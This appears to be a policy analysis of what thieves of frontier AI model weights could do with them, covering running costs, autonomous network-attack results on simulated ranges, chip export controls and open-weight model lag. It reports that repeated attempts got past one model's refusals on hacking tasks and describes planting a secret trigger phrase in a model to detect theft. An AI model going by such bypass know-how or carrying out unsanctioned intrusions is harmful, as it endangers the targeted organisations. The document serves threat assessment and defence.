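Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program and seeing whether it fails. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model AISI tried stopped improving within the usual token budget. If the same is true of other kinds of advice, someone with a slow machine can get answers about as good as those from a data center running the same weights.

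The Mac would take about half an hour to write 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The laptop would take a little over four hours, so it could still answer five or six questions a day. Speed and the lower prices of a service with many users hardly matter to a recipient who only wants advice. The main technical obstacle is that shrinking the model damages its knowledge of rare facts.

It's less clear how much harm a few answers could do. HealthBench measures the quality of an answer, not what an untrained person can do with it. Ord's exception for people seeking information about chemical or biological weapons shows why running costs wouldn't stop them, but it doesn't show that a stolen model would help them much more than books, search engines and free models do.

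### What a network attack costs

Zero Energy is a much harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest models when K3 came out, never solved it.

The successful attacks were cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest one took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Measurements by umans.ai imply that running one agent at a time would cost 18 times as much, so someone who received the weights and ran them that way would spend about $900, which many criminals could afford.

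The real world would be harder in some ways. The network had no security team watching it, and Thesis9 notes that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, but a thief who copied only the weights wouldn't face them either.

Ability separated the models that solved Zero Energy from the one that didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though it ran on a professional serving system. A thief with a more capable model and a slow server might therefore do more damage than one with last summer's model and a large data center.

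### Research projects

Some uses need a great deal of output. Anthropic's two cryptography projects each cost about $100,000 at the prices it charges customers. In one, Claude Mythos Preview spent about 60 hours finding and checking an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The other produced an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of the AES cipher. Neither attack threatens any system in use, so the projects illustrate only how much computing difficult research can take.

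During three days of the AES project, Claude wrote several hundred million tokens. If it wrote 300 million, it averaged almost 1,200 tokens per second, about the rate umans.ai got from K3 on two servers handling 64 requests at once. The full billion tokens would take those servers ten days and cost about $67,000. A well-funded criminal group could pay that, but it would also need enough skill to keep dozens of agents doing useful work.

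Directing the agents took little expertise. The person supervising the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in that kind of cryptography, and mostly advised Claude on things like keeping track of ideas. In the AES work, Claude's output at first described the problem as hopeless, and it needed prompting to look for new ideas.

Checking the results took far more human work. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see that it worked. A criminal looking for software flaws can also run an attack to see whether it gets in. Someone designing a weapon can't test each idea so easily, so a billion tokens of plausible but unchecked proposals might be of little use to them.

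### Four kinds of recipient

An individual could use a laptop or, for about $16,000, one high-memory Mac. Few could write a port or a good quantized build, so most would have to wait for someone else to make one. Individuals could do more by renting. Ten hours on a server with eight B200s costs about $1,000 at the rent assumed earlier and produces 630,000 tokens for a single agent, roughly the output in one successful run at The Last Ones.

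A criminal group could buy the cluster of four Macs, which writes about 1.3 million tokens a day, or rent two B300 servers, which could write 100 million tokens a day for about $6,700. In theory, 100 million tokens is enough for more than 150 attempts at a network like The Last Ones, though agents with long conversations would use more memory and complete fewer attempts. If the serving software has already been ported to the model, the group would need someone who can run it, which is a common enough skill. Hiring engineers to port it to a secret design would be much harder, because they would have to know what they were working on.

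A company or cloud provider already has the machines and staff to run a stolen model. It could use the model for its own programming, sell access under another name, or train a smaller model on the output (distillation). The earlier estimate for distillation was 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 2025 service generated that many every 34 minutes on about 1,800 chips, though with a smaller model.

Such a company has more to lose than the others. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any public service it suspects. A company using the model only in-house would avoid that test, but its employees might reveal the theft. Companies that rent out large machines without checking their customers also make them available to people who could never buy one.

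States vary the most in what they can do with a stolen model. A state with little computing power of its own is in about the position of a rich criminal group, except that it can protect its engineers from prosecution. A state with large data centers can run the model on thousands of jobs at once and pay people to port it properly.

| Recipient | Likely machines | Output per day | Uses within reach | Main obstacle |
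|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Laptop, one Mac, or a few hours' rent | 28,000 to 1.5 million tokens | Advice, one agent at a time | Depends on others' software |
| Criminal group | Four Macs or two rented servers | 1.3 to 100 million | Many network attacks, one research project | Porting, and staying hidden |
| Company or cloud provider | Hundreds to thousands of accelerators | Billions | Resale, distillation, in-house work | Lawsuits and discovery |
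| State with data centers | Up to about 100,000 H100 equivalents at one site | Hundreds of billions | Spying and research at scale | Chips for economy-wide use |

### Chip supply and export controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These controls matter because American companies supply so many of the chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest.

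The controls may slow a state's use of AI more than its chip count suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved faster at running agents than at plain arithmetic. If a state got no new chips that year, its share of the world's agent capacity would have fallen by more than three quarters.

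Its own machines would still work as well as before. If a larger stolen model ran at a tenth of the speed per chip that DeepSeek's service reached in 2025, the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which has 105,000 H100 equivalents, could generate nearly a trillion tokens a day. At that rate, 1 percent of the site could match the output of ten AES projects every day. Real output would also depend on memory, networks and software, which H100 equivalents measure poorly, but spying or hacking would use only a small fraction of the site's capacity even if the estimate were ten times too high.

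The controls matter more for the use Banerjee worries about most, in which a state runs a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. A million agents writing 30 tokens per second each would produce 2.6 trillion tokens a day, more than twice what the whole site could produce on this estimate. The agents would also need the same chips as the experiments they proposed. A state short of accelerators would have to choose between running agents and running experiments, and a rival with more accelerators could get more out of an equally good model.

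Chip export controls do almost nothing to limit the smaller recipients. Sixteen accelerators are a tiny part of any cloud provider's stock, and Epoch AI estimates that total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Checking who rents machines would limit these recipients more directly, unless they own enough hardware.

### What criminals already use

Criminals don't need stolen weights to use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November of a sharp increase in AI-driven attacks since September. The attackers use software, much of it originally written for security testers, that lets a model carry out the steps of an attack. They use cheap open-weight models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers.

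The NCSC doesn't think these tools give typical attackers any ability they lacked before, but they do make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the ones the NCSC has seen. An attacker who succeeds with these tools has little reason to pay for stolen weights and a server to run them on.

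Some attackers use closed models without having the weights. Lawfare describes a report by OALABS Research on a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. According to Lawfare, open-weight models can't yet run a whole campaign at an attacker's request, but they do speed up experts' work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added evidence of this speedup in October 2026, reporting that the free model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000.

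Stolen weights would still have two advantages over resold access, because the developer couldn't monitor their use or cut off access. Open-weight models share both advantages, and their remaining safeguards are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. The case for stealing a closed model therefore depends on how much better it is than the best open-weight model.

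### How far behind the free models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. By that measure, the lag in early December 2026 was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo. K3 was 95 days behind at its launch.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that open models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. In the period before that, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's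 o1-preview. The researchers see a pattern in which each generation of open models takes half as long as the last to catch up with the first closed model of its kind.

That pattern rests on only three periods, and the benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the composite score used by Cloutier and colleagues, who still prefer Fable for their own daily work. Developers can train for public tests. An undated comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and by 4 to 6 months on public tests.

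The gap is also wider in hacking. AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. On one of those networks, The Last Ones, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

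A thief could get a longer lead by stealing a model before its release. Cloutier and colleagues consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. Adding those 114 days to Raschka's 93 gives almost seven months, or about ten with the hacking lag.

A single generation of models can matter more than averages show. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't get into Zero Energy at all, and its successor got in every time. As long as no free model can do the same, a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would let a criminal group attack better-defended companies than it could before, at little cost. The copy would barely help someone writing scam emails, because free models already do that well.

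States that make strong models also gain less from stealing a released one. Chinese companies developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4, and a Chinese agency can run any of them without stealing a model. A state with data centers but no frontier developer can download the same files. Both kinds of state would gain more from stealing an unreleased model.

### Tests of output and speed

AISI could narrow the uncertainty about small recipients by reporting output tokens separately and repeating its network tests at fixed speeds. If an unshrunk model able to solve Zero Energy still succeeded at 3 tokens per second with defenders present, slow hardware would offer companies little protection. If defenders caught the model on the first day, speed would matter much more than the $50 price suggests. Running the same test with shrunken copies would show how many tokens they waste on errors.

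To compare how much models' advice helps, researchers could give two groups of untrained people a safe substitute for a dangerous task. One group would use the best free model, and the other would use a closed model with its safeguards off. Limiting both groups to a few answers a day would match what a laptop can produce.

The NCSC and police forces could publish separate counts of AI-assisted attacks that used models on the attackers' own machines, models on rented servers and resold access to closed models. If nearly all of the attacks used someone else's service, that would suggest that even open-weight models are too much trouble for most criminals to run, and a stolen model of the same size would be even more trouble. If many attackers already run models as large as K3 themselves, they have the machines and skill to run a stolen one as soon as somebody ports it.
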